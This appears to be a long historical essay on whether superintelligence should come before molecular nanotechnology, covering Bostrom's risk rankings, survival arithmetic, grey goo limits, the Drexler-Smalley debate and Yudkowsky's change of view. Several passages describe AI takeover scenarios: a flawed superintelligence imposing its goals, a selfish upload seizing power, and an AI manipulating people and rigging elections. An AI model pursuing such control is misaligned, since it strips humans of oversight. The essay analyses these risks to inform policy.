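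Bostrom listed eleven possible causes of sudden human extinction, roughly from most to least probable. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, a genetically engineered disease fifth and accidental grey goo sixth. He offered the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim, and gave no probabilities for individual causes.

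Nanotechnology came first partly because Bostrom saw two ways it could end in disaster. A terrorist might release a replicator before anyone had built an active shield. Even if a shield were built in time, countries might still enter the kind of unstable arms race that Gubrud had described.

The ranking covers only what Bostrom called "bangs", or sudden extinctions. He had three other categories of existential disaster:

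- **Crunches:** people survive but can never develop much further.
- **Shrieks:** an advanced civilisation arises but achieves only a very small part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

A flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, because it might take over the world and impose its faulty goals without killing everyone. So even in Bostrom's view, AI may have been a greater danger overall than its fourth place suggests. For example, if nanotechnology had a 6 per cent chance of causing extinction, and superintelligence had a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 4 per cent chance of causing a shriek, AI would be the larger existential risk. Bostrom gave only one overall figure, saying it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent.

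Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) replaced the four categories with human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. It still named molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence among the significant risks, along with advanced biotechnology.

### One upload in charge, or too many competing

Bostrom lists a takeover by an upload first among his shrieks. He supposes that uploading comes before human-level AI. A successful upload keeps the original person's memories, skills and values, but is much easier to improve than a brain. With enough improvement, it becomes clever enough to improve itself, as a seed AI would.

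If one upload suddenly becomes superhuman while everybody else remains near the human level, the future depends on that person's preferences, which might be selfish. Uploading could give enormous power to somebody unfit to have it even if the technology worked perfectly, whereas a badly programmed superintelligence is dangerous because its makers got something wrong.

If many uploads improve at about the same pace, no single one can take over, but Bostrom thought competition among them could still be dangerous. Uploads and AIs can copy themselves almost instantly, so competition could change their population much faster than biological evolution does. He called those who spend resources on unproductive activities "hobbyists", and they would gradually lose ground to minds that did nothing but compete. Many things people value, such as play, might turn out to be hobbies. This selection resembles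 what Hanson described in 1994, but Bostrom thought it might eventually eliminate most of what makes life worth living.

A society could protect its hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but societies that refused would outgrow it. Bostrom therefore thought the protection might require a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. This is another possible reason to want a safe AI before uploading, because such an AI could restrain both a lone upload that tried to take over and a crowd of uploads that competed too hard.

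### Differential technological development

Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, because he observed that bans are sometimes violated. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but a single violation of a ban on destructive replicators could end the world. He therefore aimed to change the order in which technologies are invented instead of relying on bans.

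In nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many independent powers could make weapons. In biotechnology, it meant speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological warfare agents. Bostrom regarded an advance that helped attack and defence equally as neutral, unless a responsible country made it and gained an advantage over its rivals. That exception is hard to apply because every government is likely to consider itself responsible.

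Superintelligence was dangerous too, but Bostrom counted it among the technologies to accelerate, for two main reasons. First, he thought people would have to face its dangers eventually, so developing it early would bring the risk sooner without adding a new one. Second, it could reduce many other risks by advising on policy and speeding up research on defences.

The second reason is that a superintelligence could shorten the interval between the first dangerous replicator and an adequate shield. Faster research could also bring replicators sooner, but Bostrom's concern was the length of that interval. Suppose it lasts five years and each year carries a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving it is then 0.93⁵, or about 70 per cent. If a superintelligence cut the interval to eight and a half months, the chance would rise to about 95 per cent. A superintelligence that obeyed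 one government might help less, because that government could use it to make weapons first.

Bostrom expected that drastic measures would be needed if nanotechnology came first. He imagined that a leading laboratory had built an assembler, that designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet and that other laboratories were close behind. He wanted a coalition of countries to restrict assemblers and monitor their use until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and could not be persuaded, he thought the coalition should use force, even a pre-emptive attack. He suggested that the coalition might compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame. Such a war could go badly wrong, especially if the target had nuclear weapons, which helps explain why he preferred superintelligence to come first.

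Bostrom allowed one main exception. Anyone who thinks the first superintelligence should be an improved upload instead of a programmed AI might have a reason to want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier. Bostrom did not say in 2002 whether he shared that preference for an upload, though he discussed uploading at length in his 2014 book. His scenario of a selfish upload is a reason to hesitate before adopting it.

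### The arithmetic of going first

Bostrom (2003) gave the clearest version of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that people may avoid the danger from nanotechnology if superintelligence comes first, but if nanotechnology comes first, they must survive it and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that creating superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, seemed to minimise the overall risk.

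Four probabilities are enough to test this:

- *a* is the chance of surviving AI if it comes first.
- *a*′ is the chance of surviving AI if it comes second.
- *n* is the chance of surviving nanotechnology if it comes first.
- *n*′ is the chance of surviving nanotechnology if it comes second.

The chance of surviving both is *a* × *n*′ if AI comes first, and *n* × *a*′ if nanotechnology comes first. AI should therefore come first when

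*a* × *n*′ > *n* × *a*′, which is the same as *n*′/*n* > *a*′/*a*.

The second form is close to Yudkowsky's claim. It compares the proportional increase in the chance of surviving each technology when the other comes first. The table starts with invented figures that favour his view and then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | *a* | *a*′ | *n* | *n*′ | Survive both, AI first | Survive both, nanotechnology first |
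|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safe AI greatly reduces the danger of nanotechnology | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| AI is much more dangerous, whenever it comes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Nanotechnology provides powerful computers that make AI more dangerous | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| A safe AI gives no protection | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
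| The extra years make AI safer | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.595 |

On the first set of figures, developing AI first gives a 57 per cent chance of survival, against 42 per cent for nanotechnology first. AI first remains better even if people have only a one-in-five chance of surviving AI, because they have to take that chance in either order. This confirms that Yudkowsky could set aside the question of which technology was safer in itself. But if even the better order gives only a 19 per cent chance of survival, people have a strong reason to look for an option that avoids or postpones AI.

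Yudkowsky expected molecular machines to build enormously powerful computers, which on his theory would make AI much easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. That would reduce *a*′ and strengthen his case for developing AI before nanotechnology.

In the last row, the years gained by waiting raise the chance of surviving AI from 60 to 85 per cent, and nanotechnology first becomes slightly better than AI first. The two orders are equally good at about 81 per cent. The recommendation to hurry AI therefore depends on two assumptions that the slogan "AI first" leaves out: that nanotechnology will arrive soon unless AI arrives before it, and that waiting does not make AI much safer.

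### If nanotechnology was not near

In practice, people were deciding whether to hurry AI, rather than choosing between the two orders compared in the table. If nanotechnology was a long way off, AI would come first even if nobody hurried it.

Let *r* be the chance that nanotechnology would overtake an unhurried AI project, and suppose that the slower pace would raise the chance of surviving AI from 60 to 70 per cent. Hurrying still gives a 57 per cent chance of surviving both technologies. Not hurrying gives

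*r* × 0.70 × 0.70 + (1 − *r*) × 0.70 × 0.95.

This equals 49 per cent if nanotechnology is certain to overtake AI and 66.5 per cent if it is certain not to. Hurrying is better only when *r* is above about 54 per cent. Yudkowsky had expected a nanowar before 2015 and a superintelligence no earlier than about 2020 unless somebody sped it up, so his estimate of *r* was probably much higher.

He had little evidence for those dates. Even Peterson and colleagues at the Foresight Institute, which existed to prepare the world for nanotechnology, later described its most advanced form as still decades away and less urgent than all the other risks they examined. Someone who accepted that view could agree with the rest of the 2001 argument and still see no reason to rush.

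### If waiting makes AI safer

Yudkowsky wrote that delaying research on Friendly AI would not make Friendliness any easier to achieve. This is reasonable, but it leaves out the better alternative of delaying AI while continuing research on Friendliness. He expected to improve his own theory "even further with time and experience", so he accepted that some of the work would benefit from more time. Whether delaying AI would help depends on whether the research would progress faster than better chips would make AI easy to build.

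*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) called the plan to hurry AI past other technologies a "reordering strategy" and said its main problem is that it leaves less time for safety research. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. At that pace, it would take more than 21 years to raise the chance of survival, *a*′, from 60 per cent to the tipping point of 81. Yudkowsky's 1999 dates put nanotechnology only five years before AI, which would raise *a*′ to just 65 per cent. The chance of success would then be 45.5 per cent if nanotechnology came first and 57 per cent if AI did. On those figures, Yudkowsky was right to prefer AI first if his dates were right.

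But a year of research may not always be worth the same amount. McAleese noted that researchers might solve the easiest problems first and then slow down. However, more researchers might join the field, and they could do more useful work once they had machines similar to the final ones. In 2001, people could only guess what kind of AI would eventually succeed, so a year gained just before superintelligence might be worth far more than a year gained then.

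If people can choose when to develop AI, they should keep waiting as long as the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of surviving it is greater than the yearly chance of some other disaster. If the chance of surviving AI is 60 per cent and rises by one percentage point in a year, the proportional improvement is about 1.7 per cent. Waiting would then be a mistake if unshielded replicators posed a 7 per cent risk each year, but sensible if all the other existential risks together came to much less than 1.7 per cent a year.

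McAleese used estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to make this comparison. Nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards together add only about 0.003 per cent a year to the risk of an existential catastrophe. Future technologies other than AI add roughly 8 per cent over the century, which is still only about 0.08 per cent a year if spread evenly, though the risk might jump suddenly as people invent new weapons. McAleese concluded that hurrying AI was not reliably beneficial, but that delaying it for centuries would be unwise.

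Bostrom had moved in the same direction by 2014. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, he thought the risks of remaining without AI were low compared with the risk of creating it. This was a major reason he had come to see fast progress in computer hardware as undesirable, whereas in 2002 he had wanted people to pursue information technology vigorously.

McAleese shares Yudkowsky's fear that cheap hardware would let too many groups build a superintelligence, but more computing power might also help with safety. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company whose computing power doubles every six months. If the company starts its development programme a year late, it can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for safety research or customers. In one scenario,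 development at full speed carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, which the company could reduce to 8 per cent by doing safety research first and finishing no more than a year late.

That result holds only if safety research is productive enough. Gan based the scenario on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The model includes rivals only as the reason for the one-year limit. It therefore shows how a company that obeyed a rule could use the extra time, but does little to address Yudkowsky's fear about groups that would not obey.

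People who agree about the rate of progress may still disagree about whether to wait, because they count different losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people already alive. He assumed that they had an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 with a safe one that could cure ageing. The risk of waiting is then ordinary death, as it was nanowar in the 2002 argument. Forty remaining years correspond to a risk of death of about 2.5 per cent a year, which is higher than the 1.7 per cent improvement in the example, so by this measure people should not wait.

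Bostrom found that an early launch is favoured when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when progress is at an intermediate rate. For many of the cases he examined, he recommended getting close to superintelligence quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström objected to the paper's "single-minded focus on people alive today". Someone who also cares about future generations loses much less from a delay and much more from extinction, and would usually wait longer.

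By 2026, some of the most prominent warnings about AI rested on the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2001 premise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to solve the problems it creates. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that society can learn about a technology's dangers by waiting as well as by developing it, and that holding back now preserves the option to stop later if the technology proves too dangerous. That option is worth little to people who expect replicators to appear at any moment, as Yudkowsky did.

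People could also put AI first by slowing nanotechnology instead of hurrying AI, as McAleese pointed out. This fits Bostrom's policy of differential technological development better than a race does. If the extra years raised the chance of surviving AI to 85 per cent, and AI still came first, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 0.85 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent, which is far higher than any result in the table. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could hold nanotechnology back for long enough, but slowing it turned out to be unnecessary.

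## 2000 to 2018: why nanotechnology came to look less dangerous

In 2002 Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology at the top of his list of likely causes of human extinction. In 2015 the charitable funder Open Philanthropy reviewed the same technology under a newer name, and its *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* concluded that the technology "does not yet pose a significant risk". A ranking can fall like this because people learn that a technology would do less harm than they feared, or because they stop expecting anyone to build it soon. The second reason is less reassuring, since a weapon built forty years later than expected can be just as destructive.

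### How waste heat limits grey goo

Joy's article prompted Robert Freitas, then at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, to calculate how fast self-copying machines could eat the living world. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, began with the smallest machine that might manage it, a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing gets in its way, a population of mass *m* grows to mass *M* in a time

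*t* = *τ* × ln(*M*/*m*),

where *τ* is the copying time. One replicator weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and all living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of replicators. The biosphere would be gone in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

Freitas then accounted for the obstacles he had set aside. Machines this small would travel at roughly the speed of the wind, so goo from a single laboratory would need about a month to cover the Earth. An attacker who scattered replicators evenly over a million sites could cut that to 40 minutes, so distance would slow an accident much more than an attack. Scarce elements might also slow replication. The molecular machine designs of the time used so much sulphur that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though other designs might need less.

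Heat is a harder limit. Freitas assumed that turning living matter into machines would release about 100 million joules (100 MJ) for every kilogram built. Replicators that had eaten a noticeable part of the biosphere would heat the whole planet, which can lose the extra heat only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the last doubling must take at least

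*t* = *E* / (2.8 × 10⁷ *T*⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷) seconds.

Here *E* is the heat released during that doubling, about 5 × 10²³ joules at 100 MJ per kilogram, and *T* is the temperature of the Earth's surface in kelvins. The bracket is the power that the Earth radiates minus the power that it absorbs from the Sun, so it measures how much extra heat the planet can shed. Freitas's results depend strongly on how efficient the replicators are:

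| Temperature of the Earth's surface | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (about 4°C of warming) | 20 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (about 19°C of warming) | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 373 K (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Once heat is the limit, each doubling takes about twice as long as the one before, so this whole phase lasts about twice as long as its last doubling. At 300 K and 100 MJ per kilogram, that makes seven months. (By the same rule, the slowest case would take more than three years, although Freitas gives only 20 months for it.)

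He thought four degrees of warming was near the level that climate scientists would notice immediately. He also wanted satellites to watch continuously for hot spots, so that defenders could act much earlier. Replicators that grew slowly enough to stay cool would need many years to consume the biosphere, and they would have to eat between 0.4 and 10 per cent of it every year just to outpace the regrowth of plants.

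One variant would give much less warning. "Grey dust" would float in the air, build copies of itself from carbon dioxide and other gases, and run on sunlight. If it spread evenly, the copies made from a single machine could block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days. People who first noticed it at 1 per cent would have about three and a half hours to respond. Growth would then level off because the machines would shade one another. Freitas proposed clearing the air with fine nets carried by defensive robots, but a single sweep would take about a day, so the defence would probably have to begin before the darkening was visible.

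In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Hal Finney (2000) argued that the numbers were valuable but the conclusion was misleading. The 20-month case assumes replicators designed to avoid detection, and he pointed out that people would surely notice the loss of New York before they measured any warming. He also doubted the figure of 100 MJ per kilogram. Plants already do better, at about 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon they fix, and a designer who wanted to avoid detection would try to waste as little heat as possible. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months shrink to about three weeks.

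Finney also objected that detecting goo is much easier than stopping it. Freitas described a defence of 10²¹ tiny robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced applications of nanotechnology imaginable, yet Freitas had it defending against attackers less efficient than grass. The warning would also come late. By Freitas's figures, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds reach the heat limit when their total weight is about 50 million tons. If they were already spread around the world, they could reach that weight in less than two hours.

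Drexler had warned in 1986 that replicators might reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Freitas showed that goo made with foreseeable chemistry would take at least a few weeks, because faster replication would release enough heat to boil the biomass it was consuming. He did much less to show that anyone could stop it. His claim that goo is "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident" rests on the difficulty of designing a machine that can digest every kind of living thing, not on the heat calculation.

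### Factories without free-living replicators

Drexler himself took this argument further in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a 2004 paper he published with Chris Phoenix, the research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarised the paper as arguing that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not copy themselves.

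A free-living replicator has to find and digest its food, power itself, carry its own instructions, and copy all the equipment for doing so. The desktop "nanofactory" that Drexler favoured by then needs none of these abilities. It contains rows of tiny machines fixed in place, with conveyors carrying parts between them. A computer controls the machines, and people supply the power and purified chemicals. Such a factory could build the parts of another factory, but it could not keep running in the wild. Only a deliberate and difficult project could produce grey goo, and such a project would not help anyone who just wanted to manufacture things cheaply.

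This was a large change from the assembler of 1986, which floated in a bottle of chemicals and copied itself, but it removed only the danger of an accident. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) estimated that molecular manufacturing could double its productive equipment in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. At that rate, a one-kilogram factory with enough chemicals and power could become 131 tons of factories in two days. Gubrud's arms race requires only this kind of growth, which could happen without any replicator getting loose.

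Drexler complained that the fear of goo had drawn attention away from more serious issues, including competition between countries. Phoenix later told Open Philanthropy that a country might use force to stop a rival from getting the technology. The safer design might make an arms race more likely, since governments would be more willing to build factories they did not expect to escape.

### Drexler, Smalley and the chemistry

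All of this assumed that somebody could build the machines. Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, a family of hollow carbon molecules, was the best-known person to deny this. In a September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that an assembler would need many fingers to control all the atoms around a chemical reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves. They would also be too sticky to let go of what they picked up.

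Drexler replied in an open letter, and the two men debated the question in *Nanotechnology* (Baum 2003), a cover story in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler said that he had never proposed such fingers, and that an assembler would hold whole molecules and bring their reactive parts together while the other atoms stayed bonded to their neighbours. Ribosomes are good evidence that this is possible in principle, because they have no fingers and yet build proteins in every living cell by joining molecules in a programmed order.

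Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry, but noted that they work in water. He argued that a machine using them could make the materials that living things make, but not steel or silicon crystals. A machine that worked without water would need an entirely different chemistry with the same precision, which he said had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler answered that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. His machines would use similar reactions but control exactly where each happened. Holding molecules in position would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart those that weren't meant to react.

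Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that he had never seen a convincing argument that the reactions that would work reliably were more than "a very, very short list". This is a better objection than his earlier one about fingers. Drexler still had to show that enough reactions would work reliably, which only experiments could do, though the objection does not prove that assemblers are impossible.

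The danger also depends on how many reactions the machines can carry out. A factory could manage with a few reliable reactions if people gave it pure ingredients and wanted only a few products. Grey goo would need enough reactions to take apart wood, leaves and flesh and rebuild them as copies of itself. Smalley's objection is therefore stronger against grey goo than against a weapons factory. It is weakest against machines that work in water, as cells do. Biologists later had a similar fear about mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones.

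Both men had reasons beyond the chemistry to care about the answer. Smalley was a leading advocate of government funding for nanotechnology and thought frightening predictions threatened public support for it. He ended the exchange by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Drexler used the danger as an argument for funding, writing that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament.

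### The 2006 review

Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent scientific review. Two days after their letters appeared, a new US law required one, but only of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves into structures without being put in place. The committee chose to consider molecular manufacturing as well. *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of the resulting National Research Council report, found that self-assembly was already practical for materials and simple devices.

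Complex machines are harder to make by simple self-assembly because it has no way to correct mistakes, and the chance of a serious one rises with the number of parts. The same arithmetic applies to any method of construction. Suppose that a machine has 70 million atoms, as Freitas's replicator does, and that placing each one is a separate step. About 93 per cent of the machines will be perfect if one step in a billion goes wrong, but practically none will be if the error rate is one in a million. Engineers can design machines to tolerate some faults, but proposals for making large objects atom by atom still depend on a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency.

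The committee considered some encouraging experiments. Researchers had used a scanning probe, a microscope with an extremely sharp tip, to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface. In 2004 others used this method to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen points in a silicon crystal. The committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at this scale, though the experiments were slow and very difficult. It estimated that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving every five years, industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years.

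The committee concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency of such manufacturing "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. It compared his work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who described space travel by rocket in 1903, 54 years before the first satellite, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

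The verdict did not refute Drexler's theory, but it gave no reason to expect assemblers soon. By 2013, even some people who worried about AI found nanotechnology embarrassing. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong post from that year, a writer with a background in materials science rated programmable replicators as less likely than superhuman AI. The writer argued that a superhuman AI could take control by manipulating people and rigging elections, so warnings about AI would be more credible if they left nanotechnology out. One commenter quoted a physics professor's remark that we already have grey goo, and it's called bacteria. Others replied that evolution does not find the best possible designs, and that nobody would judge what a jet can do by looking at birds.

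### What later reviewers feared

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review was brief and based mainly on conversations with five specialists, including Drexler and Phoenix. Most found it plausible that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they disagreed about how much it could make. Philip Moriarty, a physicist who had worked with scanning probes, expected it to succeed with only a limited range of materials. Richard Jones, another physicist, thought researchers could make progress with soft, watery machines like those in cells, but saw no clear route from those to the hard, dry factories Drexler wanted.

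They also disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought a dangerous version might be possible within a decade if people agreed on a method and invested heavily. The other three expected it to take longer. Nobody was making that investment. The US government was spending over $1.5 billion a year on nanotechnology but had no focused programme for atomically precise manufacturing, and the Foresight Institute's total revenue in 2013 was about $814,000. The specialists thought somebody watching the field closely would very probably notice dangerous capabilities approaching, unless a government developed them in secret.

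The reviewers were reassuring only about the present. They expected the technology, if it arrived, to make weapons much easier to design and mass-produce, and were especially concerned about new kinds of drones and about centrifuges for enriching uranium. Drexler suggested limiting what the factories could make, as he had with assemblers in 1986, but that would not restrain a government that built its own factories.

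Bostrom was still worried too. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom, May 4, 2015* (2015), he named three existential risks from nanotechnology: better computers that would hasten powerful AI, weapons and the arms races that might follow, and deliberately made grey goo. He found the arms races and the goo most troubling, and he thought faster progress in nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk. He no longer listed accidental grey goo, as he had in 2002, but he still feared deliberate harm.

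Umbrello and Baum (2018) gave a more favourable assessment in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, where they tried to weigh the harms against the benefits. They divided the technology's total value into terms for material wealth, the environment, military affairs, surveillance, AI, space travel and everything else. They did not put numbers on these terms, but they judged whether each was likely to be positive or negative and roughly how large it might be.

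They thought the environmental benefit might be the largest, because cheap solar panels and machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air could largely solve climate change. Solar panels have since become cheap without molecular manufacturing, so that benefit now looks smaller. They expected both good and bad military effects. Terrorists and rogue states could build powerful arsenals that were easy to hide, but cheap precision weapons might also persuade the nuclear powers to give up their bombs. On balance they tentatively expected a benefit, partly because few groups want to cause global destruction.

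Umbrello and Baum doubted that an arms race was inevitable. They noted that only ten of the world's roughly 200 countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those ran an open-ended race. This is weak evidence against the kind of race that Gubrud feared, in which arsenals could double in hours, because nuclear arsenals grow much more slowly.

Umbrello and Baum counted molecular manufacturing's effect on AI as a probable harm. The technology could produce much faster computers, on which an AI might improve itself so quickly that people had little time to correct its behaviour. Better surveillance might help governments find careless AI projects, but they thought the net effect was negative, and possibly as important as the effects on climate change and nuclear war. They concluded only tentatively that the technology would be beneficial overall, because a small chance of extinction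 through AI could outweigh all the benefits and they had no reliable estimate of that chance.

They also criticised Bostrom's argument that AI should come first, saying it presupposes that nanotechnology would otherwise do more harm than good. The argument doesn't need that assumption, since an AI could also reduce the risks of a technology that did more good than harm. But it is much weaker if nanotechnology is fairly safe. Suppose that people have a 60 per cent chance of surviving AI, whenever it comes, and a 98 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology, which an AI could raise to 99. The chance of surviving both is then 59.4 per cent if AI comes first and 58.8 per cent if nanotechnology does. If waiting made AI even one percentage point safer, it would be better for nanotechnology to come first. On figures like these, the main remaining reason to want AI first is the fear that molecular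 computers would make AI more dangerous.

### How much of the fall came from slow progress

Evidence about danger mainly reduced the fear of accidents. Freitas showed that grey goo could not spread as fast as simple doubling suggested, and Phoenix and Drexler gave a good reason why nobody would need to build anything that could become goo. But accidental goo was only sixth on Bostrom's 2002 list, so this evidence cannot explain why concern about the first item, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, also fell.

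Nobody made a comparable discovery about weapons. If Smalley's objections are correct, the factories would be less capable or impossible, but that is no reason to think capable factories would be safe. Experts surveyed at Oxford in 2008 still rated molecular weapons as likely as superintelligence to cause human extinction by 2100. Umbrello and Baum offered reasons for optimism, but these were judgments about politics, and Bostrom had reached the opposite conclusion three years earlier.

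Most of the fall in perceived risk therefore came from slow progress. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody in 2000 saw an 80 per cent chance of molecular manufacturing within thirty years and a 20 per cent chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, with accidents accounting for two of those 20 percentage points. The total risk is 16 per cent. Ruling out accidents lowers it to 14.4 per cent. Reducing the chance that anyone builds the technology in that time to 10 per cent then lowers the risk to 1.8 per cent, even though the weapons would be as dangerous as before.

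How long that reassurance lasts depends on why progress was slow. Jones blamed the difficulty of the science, while Drexler blamed the lack of agreement about whether and how to build the machines, which kept research focused on shorter-term goals. Jones also thought that about $150 million over ten years, a small sum for a government, would significantly enlarge the field. Drexler had expected since 1986 that AI would help design assemblers. If AI becomes good enough at chemistry and engineering to do that, the old forecasts of slow progress will no longer be a reason to feel safe, and the fear of an arms race will still need to be addressed.

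## 2002 to 2010: why AI came to look more dangerous

Nanotechnology came to look less dangerous mainly because nobody was building it. AI wasn't advancing quickly either, and in 2008 no program came close to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky had once hoped to see by 2006. Fear of AI grew anyway because some people, Yudkowsky most dramatically, changed their minds about what goals a superintelligence would have and what it could do with other technologies.

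### How Yudkowsky came to fear AI

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Raised in Technophilia*, recalled growing up believing that scientists and engineers were the good side in arguments about technology, and that the people who wanted to regulate them were the heirs of those who had opposed smallpox vaccination. His first doubt came in 1997 or 1998, when fellow enthusiasts claimed that molecular nanotechnology would be easy to defend against, and some talked about unbreakable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that engineers could not even secure computer networks in which they controlled every bit. During that argument he noticed for the first time that humanity might die out.

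He was already planning to build a superintelligence as fast as possible, and he now justified the plan by arguing that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. By 2008 he regarded this as a serious failure of reasoning, because a discovery that large should have made him reconsider everything. The argument may still be sound, but his certainty in 1999 is weaker evidence for it than it seemed at the time, since he would have wanted to hurry anyway.

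Eliezer Yudkowsky's original reason for building superintelligence was a moral argument he made in 1997 and later described in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If some things really matter, he reasoned, a superintelligence will discover what they are and act accordingly. If nothing matters, then nothing is lost even if it kills everyone. He concluded that people should build it either way. The argument leaves out the possibility that human lives matter and that a superintelligence knows this but doesn't care.

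Yudkowsky's posts from 1999 sound less confident than he later remembered, since he told den Otter that a superintelligence's attitude to people was a coin-flip. He may have been sure that it would do the right thing but unsure whether the right thing included keeping people alive. His memory may also be at fault. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he warned that he was not certain of the order of events, or even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. His account of changing his mind does predate 2008, though. In a mailing-list message from December 2004, he already described himself as having been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

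Yudkowsky changed his mind over several years. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, from September 2008, he explained that he first took up Friendly AI as a contingency plan, in case his moral philosophy was wrong. That made it easier to admit a 10 per cent chance of error, then 20 per cent, but no single admission was large enough to upset his strategy. He gave up an idea for a huge open-source AI project, but he still wanted the Singularity Institute to start programming as soon as it had the money, and he still repeated the usual arguments against restricting technology. *Creating Friendly AI*, which argued for hurrying, belongs to this period.

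He finally gave up the old view in late 2002, when he grasped the idea of an optimisation process. This is any process that steers the world towards a narrow set of outcomes that would hardly ever come about by chance. Natural selection, for example, produced both the eye and wasp larvae that eat caterpillars alive, because both helped animals reproduce. A process can be extremely good at reaching its target, whatever the target is. More intelligence would make an AI better at reaching its target, but would not in itself give the AI a reason to swap that target for a kinder one.

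This is a strong objection to the belief that an intelligent AI would automatically be benevolent, but it does not show that an AI's makers would fail to choose a good goal for it. Yudkowsky also claimed that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a designer who does not know how to give an AI a particular goal will almost certainly fail to give it a good one. A critic on LessWrong later replied, correctly, that engineers do not pick minds at random from all possible minds. The dispute then becomes how reliably engineers can give an AI the goal they intend, which nobody could measure before there were capable AIs to test.

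### What became of the race against nanotechnology

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, but had still believed that the Singularity could not go wrong. If people survived long enough to reach it, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". He had spent years comparing his project with its rivals. Once he gave up that belief, he saw that finishing first was not enough, because even the best project available could kill everyone. His new rule was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

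Suppose that an AI built in a hurry has a 1 per cent chance of being safe, that ten more years of theory would raise this to 20 per cent, and that a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology. Hurrying then makes sense only if humanity has less than a 5 per cent chance of surviving those ten years. Someone who thinks a hurried AI would almost certainly be fatal can therefore be very frightened of nanowar and still prefer to wait.

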